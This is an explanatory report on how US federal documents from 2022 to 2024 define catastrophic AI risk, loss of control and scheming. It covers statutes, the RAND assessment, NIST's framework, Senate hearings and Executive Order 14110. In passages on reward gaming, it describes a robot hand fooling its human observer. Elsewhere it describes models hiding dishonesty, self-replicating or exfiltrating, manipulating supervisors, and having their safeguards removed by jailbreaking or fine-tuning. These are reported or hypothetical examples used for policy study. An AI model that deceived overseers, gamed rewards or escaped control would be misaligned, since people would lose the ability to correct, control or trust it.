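# Catastrophic risk and loss of control in US federal AI policy documents

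## Kinds of federal document, and the law before October 2023

Since 2022 the US Congress, two presidents and several federal agencies have produced texts that treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a possible source of catastrophe. These texts describe the danger in different ways. Some cover weapons that a person could build with a model's help, and some set a threshold, in deaths or dollars, above which an event counts as a catastrophe. From October 2023 on, several also cover the behaviour of the model itself, such as deceiving the people who run it or escaping their control.

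Legal duties depend on the wording. A definition can cover one event and exclude another that looks similar to an engineer, so a company would have to report only the first to the government.

*Misuse risk* is the risk that a person uses a model to do harm, for example by getting a recipe for poison from a chatbot. *Loss of control* is when an AI system acts in ways its developers or operators do not intend and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. *Scheming* is when an AI system deceives the people who build or run it, for example by hiding its abilities or aims. Scheming can lead to loss of control, but either can happen alone. Owners can lose control of a badly built trading program that deceives no one, and testers can catch a model deceiving them and switch it off. A *severity floor* is the minimum harm (deaths, injuries, dollars) that an event must cause or threaten for a definition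 to apply.

### What each kind of document can do

| Document | Who makes it | Does it bind private companies? | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Yes, if it places duties on them | Congress repeals or amends it, or a court strikes it down |
| Bill | Any member of Congress | No | It lapses when the two-year Congress ends, unless it has become law |
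| Executive order | The president | Only through a power that the Constitution or a statute already gives the president | A later president revokes it, Congress overrides it, or a court blocks it |
| National security memorandum | The president | Same limit as an executive order | A later president revokes or replaces it |
| Agency guidance | An agency | No, unless a statute, rule or contract makes it a condition | The agency withdraws or rewrites it |
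| Committee report | A committee of the House or Senate | No | It has no legal force to undo |

Many statutes on AI only give orders to agencies and put no duty on companies, so a reader has to check whom each law addresses.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the people who work for him. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, is typical. It gives instructions to "executive departments and agencies", and its definition of "agency" excludes the independent regulatory agencies. The U.S. Code reprints the order beneath the statutory definition of AI, but this doesn't add to its legal force. To impose requirements on a company, a president must use a power that Congress has already granted. Presidents can issue and revoke orders quickly. President Trump revoked Order 14110 on the day he returned to office in January 2025.

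A national security memorandum works in much the same way, but the president directs it mainly at defence and intelligence officials and can keep parts of it secret.

A regulation is a rule that an agency makes using authority from Congress, usually after taking public comments, and companies that break it can face penalties. Agency guidance is easy to confuse with regulation, but it is only advice. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency whose documents come up most often in this field, writes voluntary technical guidance and cannot fine an AI developer for ignoring it. Committee reports have even less force than guidance, though judges sometimes read them to work out what Congress meant by a phrase.

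The exact words of a statute have mattered more since 2024. Courts had generally deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright*. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook on legal definitions of AI, concludes that lawmakers can no longer leave it to agencies to get definitions right. Vague definitions are now riskier, but that conclusion goes a bit far, since the Court left Congress free to expressly authorize an agency to define a term.

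### Four questions to ask of a definition

Any definition of AI risk in a federal document can be taken apart with four questions. Which systems does it cover? Does the harm come from human misuse or from the model's own behaviour? Is there a severity floor? And what duty follows? Here is an invented clause to try them on:

> The developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations shall report to the Secretary any event in which a person uses the model to cause ten or more deaths.

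The figure of 10^26 is a compute threshold. Drafters use it to pick out the largest models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them.

Suppose that a very large model copies itself to an outside server during a test and hides the copy. Engineers need two days to find and delete it, but nobody is hurt. Under the clause as it stands, the developer has no obligation to the government, because no person misused the model and nobody died.

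If the clause instead covered any event in which "the model, against its developer's instructions, causes ten or more deaths", there would still be no report, because of the ten-death minimum. The clause might also no longer cover the poisoner who used a chatbot's recipe, if the model did nothing its developer had forbidden.

If the rule also dropped the deaths and required a report whenever "the model acts against its developer's instructions", it would then cover the escaped copy. But it would also cover every chatbot that swears at a customer after its developer told it not to. This makes rules on loss of control hard to draft. A minimum number of deaths excludes the near misses that would serve as warnings, while a rule with no minimum covers too many trivial cases. A drafter can try a middle course, such as covering events that create a serious *risk* of ten deaths, but then somebody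 has to estimate the risk.

If "any AI system" replaced the compute threshold, the clause would cover even a hospital's scheduling software. Changing "shall report" to "is encouraged to report" would make the clause voluntary, while "shall shut down the model and report" would make it one of the strictest AI rules in the country.

Federal drafters usually build on an existing definition of AI. Adams and colleagues traced the first one in federal law to the defense authorization act that Congress passed in 2018. That definition has five parts, one of which covers systems that work in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight". Congress wrote a tighter version in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Many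 executive orders of both the Biden and Trump administrations use the 2020 wording.

The phrase "human-defined objectives" is slightly awkward for discussing loss of control, where the concern is that a system will pursue objectives nobody gave it. This probably doesn't matter much in court, because the definition depends on what a system *can* do, and a model that pursues other objectives could still be capable of working towards a human's. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose definition many governments borrow, has since changed its wording to "explicit or implicit objectives", which avoids the problem.

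### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

In December 2022, Congress passed its first law on risks to civilization as a whole, in terms broad enough to include AI. The law began as a Senate bill that Rob Portman, a Republican, introduced that June with Gary Peters, a Democrat, and two others. The bill would have directed the president to set up an interagency committee on global catastrophic risk. It covered events that could "significantly harm, set back, or destroy human civilization", according to the summary in ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022). The bill did not pass on its own, and LegiScan's tracking page, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), lists it as dead in the Senate. Congress instead put a version of it into the defense authorization act for fiscal 2023, an annual bill to which other measures are often added because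 it nearly always passes. That act became law on 23 December 2022.

Congress defined existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". Global catastrophic risk is the broader term, covering events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Neither definition sets a numerical threshold. The U.S. Code version of the second definition no longer includes the word "destroy", but this seems to make no difference, since an event that destroyed civilization would also harm it.

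The Act's list of threats covers AI without naming it. Congress listed pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change, and "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies". AI falls under the last item, and the words "intentional or accidental" are broad enough to cover both misuse and loss of control. They also cover scheming, whether or not a model that deceives its operators does so "intentionally".

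The Act is less consistent about how severe the harm must be. A *risk* must involve harm to civilization at the global scale, but a *threat* need only be something that may cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure", with no requirement that the damage be global. A separate definition of "catastrophic incident" covers even extraordinary damage or disruption "in an area". An AI-assisted attack that took down one country's power grid could therefore be a catastrophic threat under the Act without setting back civilization as a whole.

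All the duties fall on the government. The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had to coordinate an assessment with officials from across the executive branch, including NASA and the Geological Survey. The Secretary then had to report to four congressional committees within a year, and every ten years after that. Congress asked for experts' estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences given separately, and for a forecast of whether the risk would rise or fall over the next ten years.

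Congress also called for a plan to keep civilians alive and an exercise to test it. It told planners to assume that several levels of critical infrastructure were gone, state governments were largely inoperable, and the military was too busy or too damaged to help.

The Act requires nothing of AI companies. Under its rules of construction, the Secretary gains no new authority beyond coordinating the assessments and reports.

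The case for this kind of law is mostly about cost. In *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, compared the $16 trillion that COVID-19 had cost the United States with a White House estimate of $65 billion for preventing the next pandemic. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who both take such risks seriously, have nonetheless said it would be perverse if studying possible catastrophes drew attention away from those already under way.

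### What RAND told the government about AI

Homeland Security and FEMA asked RAND, a research institute that runs a federally funded centre for the department, to do the assessment. The result was *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024). RAND announced it on 31 October 2024 in a newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), about ten months after the department's own report to Congress was due. The assessment is research for the government and does not necessarily reflect the department's official opinion.

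At this stage, the team narrowed "emerging technologies" to AI, giving it a separate chapter and covering synthetic biology under pandemics.

The AI chapter's central claim is that AI has no physical effect of its own, unlike an asteroid or a bomb, and is dangerous mainly because it makes other dangers worse. Willis and colleagues described two ways this can happen. A malicious person can use AI to cause a catastrophe, or AI can influence critical systems "in ways that are misaligned with human goals". The same distinction between misuse and the model's own behaviour recurs in the later federal documents.

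Their best example of misuse is a 2022 experiment in which researchers took a generative model meant for drug discovery, changed its scoring to reward toxicity, and got designs for new chemical weapons. One of the researchers remarked that anyone who could code could repeat the work with free models and public toxicity data, but that making the molecules would be harder. Willis and colleagues likewise argued, more generally, that knowledge alone does not produce a chemical or biological weapon.

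Developers train an AI system on a stand-in for what they want, which can lead it to misbehave. In a 2017 experiment, researchers trained a robot hand to grab a ball, using scores from a human observer who watched its attempts on camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it looked as if it had grabbed the ball, and the observer rewarded it.

Training a model to be honest has the same problem. A trainer can punish only the lies he catches, so training will favour lying if it is a quick route to the goal and the penalty is small. Willis and colleagues cited early research in which attempts to train dishonesty out of a model risked making it better at hiding its dishonesty. They also raised the possibility that AI could copy itself and evade detection, as computer worms do. Later bills use the terms "scheming" and "loss of control" for these problems.

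They were sceptical that all this mattered much. They considered an AI system setting off a weapon that no human meant to use the least likely of their nuclear scenarios. They thought a faulty warning system was much more likely to convince a human to launch. They called the likelihood of AI taking over from humanity over a century unknowable and found "no compelling evidence that such a scenario could occur in the next 30 years". Even if people did lose control of a very capable system, they added, it was unclear how a catastrophe would follow.

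The 30-year sentence is the nearest thing to an answer to the Act's 30-year question on this point. Its footnote cites two works, one about AI consciousness and the other about whether the sudden new abilities of large language models are a "mirage" of measurement. Neither is a study of whether AI could take over, so they are thin support for a claim about three decades of technology. The sentence also fits poorly with the chapter's own statement that little empirical evidence exists on the likelihood or consequences of AI risk. If the evidence is that poor, we would expect to find no compelling evidence for takeover whether or not the danger was real.

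Willis and colleagues called the risk of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain", meaning that analysts cannot agree on the right model or the odds, and gave no probability of their own. They gave rates for asteroids and supervolcanoes, such as a supereruption roughly every 15,000 years, but for AI they relied on surveys, which the chapter treats as opinion. In a 2022 poll of 559 machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that advanced AI would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, on the order of human extinction. A 2016 poll had found the same figure, and a similar one in 2019 found 2 percent.

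The team's advice on reducing the risk was fairly standard: testing systems, keeping humans in charge of high-risk decisions, monitoring systems after release, and keeping the ability to modify them or roll them back. But the team marked planning for response and recovery as "not applicable" to AI, since nobody could say which catastrophe to plan for. That leaves a gap, because planning for the aftermath was one of the main things Congress wanted from the Act.

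RAND's own work has since given loss of control more prominence. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) lists "loss of human control" with cyberattacks and bioweapons among the catastrophic harms behind growing concern about AI. The study gathered the views of 24 US experts on which legal measures might reduce the danger. It reflects a change in what policy researchers worry about, but does not provide new evidence of how likely loss of control is.

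### NIST's framework and its advice to stop

The other main federal text from before October 2023, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), was by contrast written for the organisations that build and use AI, and it had no legal force over them. In the same 2020 Act that supplied the definition of AI, Congress had told NIST to write the framework. It came out in January 2023, after 18 months of work with more than 240 outside organisations.

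NIST treated risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how large its consequences would be. The harm can fall on people, organisations or wider systems. This covers much more than catastrophe, and includes the risks from a biased hiring tool as well as those from a weapon. The document, *AI RMF 1.0* for short, sorts the work of managing risk into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. It also lists the qualities of a trustworthy system, such as being safe, secure, explainable and fair.

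NIST mentioned catastrophic risk in its discussion of which risks to deal with first. It advised that when a system presents an unacceptable level of risk, its development and deployment should stop safely until people can manage the risk well enough. Its examples of unacceptable risk were cases where significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already happening, or catastrophic risks are present.

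That last example is very strong. The advice applies even if nobody has been hurt or is about to be. It covers development as well as release, so a developer following it would have to stop work even on an unreleased model. It applies whether the risk comes from a malicious user or from the model itself.

The rest of the framework weakens this sentence. NIST gave no threshold for "catastrophic" and no test for when such a risk is "present". It left each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate, so the judgement falls to the company with the most to lose from stopping. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page also describes the framework as "intended for voluntary use". A developer could have concluded that its own model posed a catastrophic risk and continued training without breaching any duty under the framework.

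Some researchers saw the need for more detail before NIST published the final version of its framework. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) aimed to give practical guidance on events with "very high or catastrophic consequences at societal scale". Like the framework, this guidance was voluntary. The researchers revised their paper in February 2023, a month after NIST published. NIST is now revising the framework, as the White House told it to do in 2025.

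## What Congress was told about extreme AI risk in 2023 and 2024

Four months after NIST released its framework, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee began asking AI companies in public how badly their technology could go wrong. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was its senior minority member. On 16 May 2023 they heard from Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry; and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer. On 25 July they heard from Dario Amodei, head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcripts of the two hearings share the main title *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

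At the first hearing, Blumenthal read Altman an old statement of his, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman may have been thinking of the effect on jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Marcus interjected that he doubted employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman still hadn't told them what was. Altman replied that he feared the industry could "cause significant harm to the world" and that this might happen in many ways, but he didn't describe any of them.

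Near the end of the hearing, Hawley listed the dangers he saw: lost jobs, lost privacy, manipulation of behaviour and opinions, and damaged elections. He asked whether he had missed anything, then moved on before anyone could answer. His list did not include weapons or loss of control. The tone had changed by July, when Blumenthal opened with the image of a self-replicating machine that resists being turned off.

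### Claims about weapons

Amodei made the most specific claim. He told a Senate Judiciary Committee panel that Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to study whether AI could help people misuse biology. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that isn't on Google or in textbooks, which he said helps keep people safe. He said the AI tools of 2023 could fill in some of those steps, though incompletely and unreliably. He saw a substantial risk that AI would be able to fill in all of them in two to three years, allowing many more people to carry out a large attack.

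This is a clear example of misuse risk, but senators had to take a lot on trust. Amodei gave no figures at the hearing for how much the models helped, and he called his forecast "a straightforward extrapolation". He added that the officials he had briefed found the results disquieting, but their reaction is better evidence of their views than of the risk. RAND's researchers also later stressed that lack of know-how is only one barrier, and the others would remain if it were removed.

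In May, Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman which abilities should bring a model under regulation. Altman suggested the ability to manipulate people's beliefs and the ability to help create new biological agents.

Bengio and Amodei both thought that publishing powerful models for anyone to download would make misuse worse. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch how people use it, cut off a user or change what the model will do. It can do none of this once people have downloaded the model and run it themselves. Amodei conceded that the open models released so far carried fairly limited risks, but he worried about what would follow if open models kept growing.

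### Claims about systems escaping control

Stuart Russell, who had spent a decade on the problem of control, asked in his written testimony how people can keep power forever over entities that will eventually become more powerful than they are (*Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, 2023). At the hearing he traced the danger to badly specified objectives, which he called the King Midas problem. His example was social media, where companies trained algorithms to maximise clicks and the algorithms learned to do so by manipulating users. Russell said large language models are worse in one respect, because nobody knows what their objectives are. They learn by imitating humans and probably pick up human goals as a result.

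Bengio used the phrase "loss of control of superhuman AIs" in his opening statement. He told senators to look at four things: who has access to a system, whether it acts as intended, how intelligent it is, and how much it can affect the world. By this reasoning, regulators could intervene in several ways even if nobody knows how to fix a system's goals. For example, an intelligent system with bad goals is less dangerous if it can't reach the internet.

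Altman came closest to proposing a legal test, in May. Senator John Kennedy had asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everyone, and to say what rules they would make as king or queen for a day. Altman said he would test whether a model could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy itself and get out of its developer's computers. Such a test sets no minimum level of harm, so a model could fail it in the laboratory, before release and without anyone being hurt.

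The witnesses in 2023 had no example of an AI system escaping human control. The closest was Auto-GPT, open-source software that let a chatbot use the internet and write code with less human direction. Marcus told the Senate Judiciary Committee's panel that it frightened him, mostly because of cybersecurity. Amodei was calmer in July, saying that such systems weren't very effective yet but showed where the technology was going. The witnesses therefore based their warnings about loss of control on how AI training works and where the trend pointed.

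The word "control" also caused some confusion. Hawley called the control of AI a "huge, huge problem", but he meant control by a handful of companies and governments. He and Russell could have agreed that control was the central issue while worrying about different things.

### Licences, recalls and kill switches

| Witness | When systems might escape control | What the witness asked for |
|---|---|---|
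| Altman | Unsure, but "maybe not super far" | A new agency to license models above a threshold, safety tests, independent audits |
| Marcus | General AI in perhaps 50 years; much more self-improvement in 2 years or 20 | Safety review before mass release, an agency with recall powers, an international body |
| Montgomery | Gave no date; systems are "within our control today" | Rules for risky uses, with existing regulators in the lead |
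| Amodei | Somewhat later than the two to three years for bioweapons | Tests before release, a secure chip supply chain, money for measurement |
| Bengio | A few years to a couple of decades | Licences, as much spending on safety as on capability, labs to work on defences against rogue AI |
| Russell | Gave no date | An agency, forced recalls, a kill switch |

The dates vary too much for all of them to be useful to a legislator. Bengio was frank about this and said that research is impossible to predict. He was less careful when he told senators that good regulation might cut the chance of a rogue AI by a factor of 100. He mentioned "my calculations" but gave neither those nor the starting probability, and the number is of little use without them.

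Montgomery wanted "precision regulation", with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses of AI and no general rules for the technology itself. Senator Lindsey Graham could hardly believe that IBM saw no need for a new agency, though Montgomery later told Senator Cory Booker that she could imagine the need for one. Senator Mazie Hirono raised a better objection, that tools are hard to sort by use because the same one can write a joke or help with election fraud. Rules about uses would also come too late if a model copied itself to outside computers during training, before anyone had put it to use.

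Russell's proposals went furthest. He wanted a kill switch that must activate if a system breaks into other computers or replicates itself. He also wanted the government to force any system that broke the rules off the market until its maker could show that the system would never break them again. Such a recall could bankrupt a company, and Russell intended that risk to give companies a strong reason to understand their own products. He thought no public budget could fund the same effort, since by his figures investors were putting about $10 billion a month into start-ups working on general AI.

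The incentive is good, but the remedies work best on systems that their owners still control. A company can withdraw a chatbot from sale, but it can't recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. A kill switch is useful only if it still works after the system has spread to other people's machines.

Amodei put measurement first. He warned that without reliable tests any regulator would become a rubber stamp, and he expected at least one system to pass its tests and still be dangerous. Altman suggested deciding which models need a licence either by a compute threshold, which would be easier, or by a definition of dangerous capabilities, which would be more accurate. Both ideas appear in later federal documents.

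Blumenthal raised the idea of requiring AI companies to report incidents, which may have been the most practical idea of the two hearings. He noted that airlines report accidents to the government, but an AI company that discovers an "Oh, my God, how did that happen?" incident can keep it secret. All three July witnesses nodded when he asked whether they would favour a duty to report.

A pause had much less support. Marcus had signed an open letter calling for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but said he took it "spiritually, not literally". Altman preferred safety standards to a halt of fixed length, and Booker said nobody was going to pause.

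### The sceptics' case

None of the six witnesses flatly denied that AI could become catastrophic. People who reject that idea got a better hearing on 6 December 2023, when Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues held a closed meeting titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", one of a series called the AI Insight Forums. Several participants published their views.

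Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superhuman AI, was the most pessimistic. He argued in his written statement that if developers build AI smarter than humans without understanding it much better than they do today, they will lose control of it. He wanted domestic regulation, controls on computing hardware and an international coalition.

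Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and investor, took the other side. In his newsletter that month, he described trying to get GPT-4 to kill everyone. He gave the model a function and told it that calling the function would start a nuclear war. He asked it to reduce carbon emissions and pointed out that humans cause most of them. However he phrased the request, the model never called the function and instead chose options such as a publicity campaign about climate change.

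Ng's experiment with GPT-4 is evidence against the crudest scenario, in which a machine takes an instruction literally and wipes out humanity to comply. It is much weaker evidence against Bourgon's concern, which was about systems more capable than their makers, because GPT-4 was not such a system. Still, Ng was right that people who ask for licences and shutdown powers ought to show the danger, and in 2023 they had arguments but no incidents. A theory whose evidence all lies in the future is also hard to refute, which should make anyone a bit uneasy about legislating on it.

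The reply at the time was that nobody had good tools for detecting the danger. Amodei told senators that it is hard to tell whether a model is safe just by talking to it, and that without testing "we're blind". This is a strong argument for funding tests but a weaker one for licensing, because a lack of evidence caused by poor tests doesn't show that better ones would find anything.

Another complaint was that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms already under way. When Senator Peter Welch asked about the perils of a new agency, Montgomery answered that Congress might fail to hold companies responsible for the harm they were doing today. In *US Senate Hearing ‘Oversight of AI’*, Anthony Aguirre (2023) of the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the pause letter, listed discrimination and disinformation together with "catastrophic and even existential risks". Amodei similarly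 said that a testing system built for one danger can later be used for others. Judging by the hearings, the worry about distraction seems overdone, since senators in May spent far more time on elections, copyright and jobs than on extinction.

The complaint that regulation would favour incumbents is stronger. Senator Dick Durbin remarked that he couldn't recall large companies ever coming to plead for regulation. The obvious cynical explanation is that licensing would only inconvenience rich companies while shutting out poorer competitors. Marcus warned of rules so burdensome that "only the big players can do it". Ng went further in an October interview, accusing large technology firms of stoking fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with free, open models. Hawley distrusted agencies because he thought industries tend to capture them, and he proposed letting injured people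 sue instead. Marcus answered that lawsuits can take a decade.

Altman replied that the burden should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, with lighter rules for start-ups and open-source projects. That would help if whoever set the threshold kept it high. But companies' motives are only a guide to how carefully we should read their proposals. Bengio and Russell, both professors, gave the subcommittee the fullest warnings about loss of control, and Bengio wanted non-profit organisations to do the work on defences.

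### Former insiders in September 2024

On 17 September 2024 the subcommittee heard from four people who had worked at or helped to govern AI companies. David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta, and Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, focused on nearer-term problems. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that people inside the companies saw AI differently from people outside. She said many of them expected to build machines as intelligent as humans within ten or twenty years, and some within one to three, and that many also believed this could lead to human extinction. She asked for transparency rules, outside audits and protection for whistleblowers.

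William Saunders, who had worked on safety research at OpenAI, told Congress he thought human-level AI might come in as little as three years. To illustrate the weapons risk, he cited o1, a model OpenAI had released five days before his testimony, which could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. He also testified that for long periods hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have bypassed the company's security and stolen its most advanced systems.

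Saunders's account of losing control was more precise than anything senators had heard in 2023. He began with the weakness the robot hand had exposed, that supervisors reward what *looks* right, and warned that a smarter model could manipulate them or hide its misbehaviour until after release. He expected this behaviour, known as scheming, but did not claim to have seen it. He had belonged to the team meant to solve this problem, but OpenAI had since disbanded the team. He also asked for whistleblower protection and independent testing.

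### The Blumenthal and Hawley framework

Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed AI legislation about a year before Saunders spoke. In June 2023 they introduced a bill to deny AI companies the legal shield that protects social media, and on 8 September they published a one-page outline of a broader law, the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. Its central proposal, similar to what Altman had asked for, was that an independent body should license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To keep a licence a developer would have to manage risks, test models before release and report adverse incidents.

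The senators listed breaches of privacy and civil rights, fake sexual images, child abuse material and election interference as grounds for lawsuits. Under national security, they proposed keeping advanced AI away from China, Russia and other adversaries. They did not name loss of control or biological weapons, although Amodei had given them a timeframe for the biological weapons risk six weeks earlier.

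One phrase from the July hearing did carry over into the framework, but with a different meaning. At the hearing, Blumenthal had used "safety brakes", a term he credited to Microsoft, for the ability to shut down a system that was spreading like a virus. In the framework, safety brakes included telling people when AI was making decisions about them and letting them ask for a human review. Those measures could help someone whom a computer has turned down for a loan, but they would not stop a system that replicates itself.

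A licensing body could still have addressed loss of control by making Altman's self-replication test a condition of the licence, or by counting an escape as an adverse incident. The outline left those choices open, so a regulator who considered loss of control science fiction could have ignored it. Like the Senate roadmap and House task force report of 2024, the outline imposed no duties on companies. The two senators first wrote loss of control and scheming into a bill in 2025.

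## The 2023 executive order and the dual-use foundation model

Seven weeks after Blumenthal and Hawley published their outline, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October, using an existing power to make AI companies report to the government. Most of the order gave work to federal agencies, on subjects from civil rights to the labelling of synthetic images. Section 4 also applied to private developers building what the order called a "dual-use foundation model". "Dual-use" is an export-control term for goods with both civilian and military uses, and a foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. The order's definition appears to be the first in a federal document to include a model's ability to evade human control.

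### The definition, piece by piece

A dual-use foundation model had to meet every element of the definition in section 3(k). It had to be trained on "broad data", such as a large share of the text on the internet, which excluded a model trained only on chest X-rays. It also had to generally use self-supervision, in which the training software hides part of the data and the model learns by guessing what is missing. A language model learns this way when it predicts the next word of a sentence. Nobody has to label the data by hand, so developers can use far more of it. The word "generally" leaves room for later stages of training in which people rate the model's answers.

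The model must contain "at least tens of billions of parameters". Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Strictly, "tens of billions" means at least 20 billion, but the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president, used 10 billion as the cut-off in its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

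The model must also be "applicable across a wide range of contexts". Chatbots easily meet this requirement, but a chess program doesn't, however well it plays. The criteria so far fit most large language models, whether or not they are dangerous.

The rest of the definition covers a model that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" high performance at certain dangerous tasks, so a model can qualify because of a skill it doesn't yet have. People usually add such skills by fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further on new examples. NTIA noted that this usually takes far less knowledge, money and computing power than training a model from scratch. The order never defined "easily", so it isn't clear whether a modification that takes a skilled team a month would count.

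The tasks must "pose a serious risk" to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety. The definition requires only that the risk be "serious" and sets no threshold in deaths or dollars. It assesses the risk of the task regardless of how the developer uses the model, so a model that is very good at designing pathogens would meet the definition even if nobody outside the developer had ever been allowed to use it.

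### Weapons, hacking and evasion of control

Biden's order gave three examples of dangerous performance, introduced by the words "such as", so other dangers could also count.

One example was a model that makes it much easier for non-experts to develop, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Amodei had described this risk to senators in July. The mention of non-experts narrows the example considerably. It would not cover the help that Saunders said o1 could give experts, though the general wording about serious risk might still have covered it.

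The order's hacking example was a model that enables powerful attacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws across a wide range of targets. The example does not cover a model that only writes convincing fraudulent emails, although NTIA thought freely available models might help attackers most with this kind of deception in the near term.

The definition's remaining example was "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation", which is closer to scheming than to loss of control in general. A model that spread openly to so many machines that nobody could switch it off would have escaped control without deceiving anyone, so a lawyer would have to rely on the definition's general wording to cover it. The verb "permitting" also leaves unclear who does the evading. The example arguably covers a trader who uses a chatbot to hide his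 losses from his supervisors, although NTIA read it as being about AI systems that evade human control.

The definition depends on what a model can do, so a model able to deceive its overseers would meet it even if it had never tried to. The definition can therefore apply before a disaster happens. But a tester would have to measure how well a model can deceive people, and the model might hide that ability from the tester.

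### Why safeguards made no difference

Under the order, a model met the definition of a dual-use foundation model even if its developer gave it to users with "technical safeguards" meant to keep them from using its unsafe capabilities. A chatbot that refused to explain how to make nerve gas, for example, could still meet the definition.

Safeguards usually leave a model's underlying ability in place. Users can sometimes get round them with cleverly worded requests, a practice known as jailbreaking. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can also remove the refusals by fine-tuning the model. The developer can't take the weights back once they are released. NTIA gave the example of the French company Mistral, which released its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party can control. Someone who stole the weights of a private model would be in the same position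 as someone who had downloaded a public one.

If the definition had taken safeguards into account, a developer could have avoided the reporting requirement by adding a filter. Instead, the developer had to report anyway and could describe the filter when it did. This is a sensible way to decide who should report to the government, but it would be a harsh basis for banning a model because it disregards safeguards that work.

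### The duty to report

Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing these models or showed an intent to. They had to tell the government about:

- their training plans, and how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model or try to make it misbehave, and what the company had done to meet its safety objectives

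NIST was to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, whether a model could copy or spread itself, and whether it could use software "to influence real or virtual events". That last phrase is broad enough to cover an AI agent that books flights. Five months earlier, Altman had proposed to the Senate that models have to pass a similar test for self-replication before release. Under the order, a model that copied itself in a test could still be sold, as long as its developer reported the result.

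A larger gap was that the order did not require companies to run any of these four kinds of test. A company that had never tested whether its model could replicate itself had no result to report, which may even have given careless companies a reason not to test.

Biden demanded these reports under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to ensure that American industry can supply the country's defence. The Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including to study whether industry can support the national defence. Commerce used the Act to send a mandatory survey to AI developers on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline.

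Commerce justified using a law about defence supplies to question AI companies by arguing that military equipment, signals intelligence and cybersecurity all increasingly use AI, so the government has to know which models exist and whether they are reliable. This argument supports questions about reliability and theft well. It is weaker for questions about self-replication, though Commerce also argued that industry had to prepare for enemies using dangerous models. The power it relied on allowed it to collect information, but not to order a company to stop training.

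### The thresholds and the arithmetic

Biden's order applied to planned models as well as finished ones, and nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities before it exists. The order therefore added thresholds based on computing power, to apply until the Secretary of Commerce set others. A rule that Commerce proposed in 2024 used slightly different thresholds (Federal Register, 2024).

| What triggers a report | Order of October 2023 | Proposed rule of September 2024 |
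|---|---|---|
| Training a model | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Training a model mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Having a computing cluster | Capacity of 10^20 operations per second, links faster than 100 gigabits per second, all in one data centre | Capacity above 10^20 operations per second, links faster than 300 gigabits per second, no single-site condition |

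An operation here is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. A common rule of thumb for language models gives the total for a training run:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes roughly four more.

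A model with a trillion (10^12) parameters therefore uses about 6 × 10^12 operations per token, so it crosses the 10^26 threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters would need ten times as many. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, only the parameters in use count in the formula.

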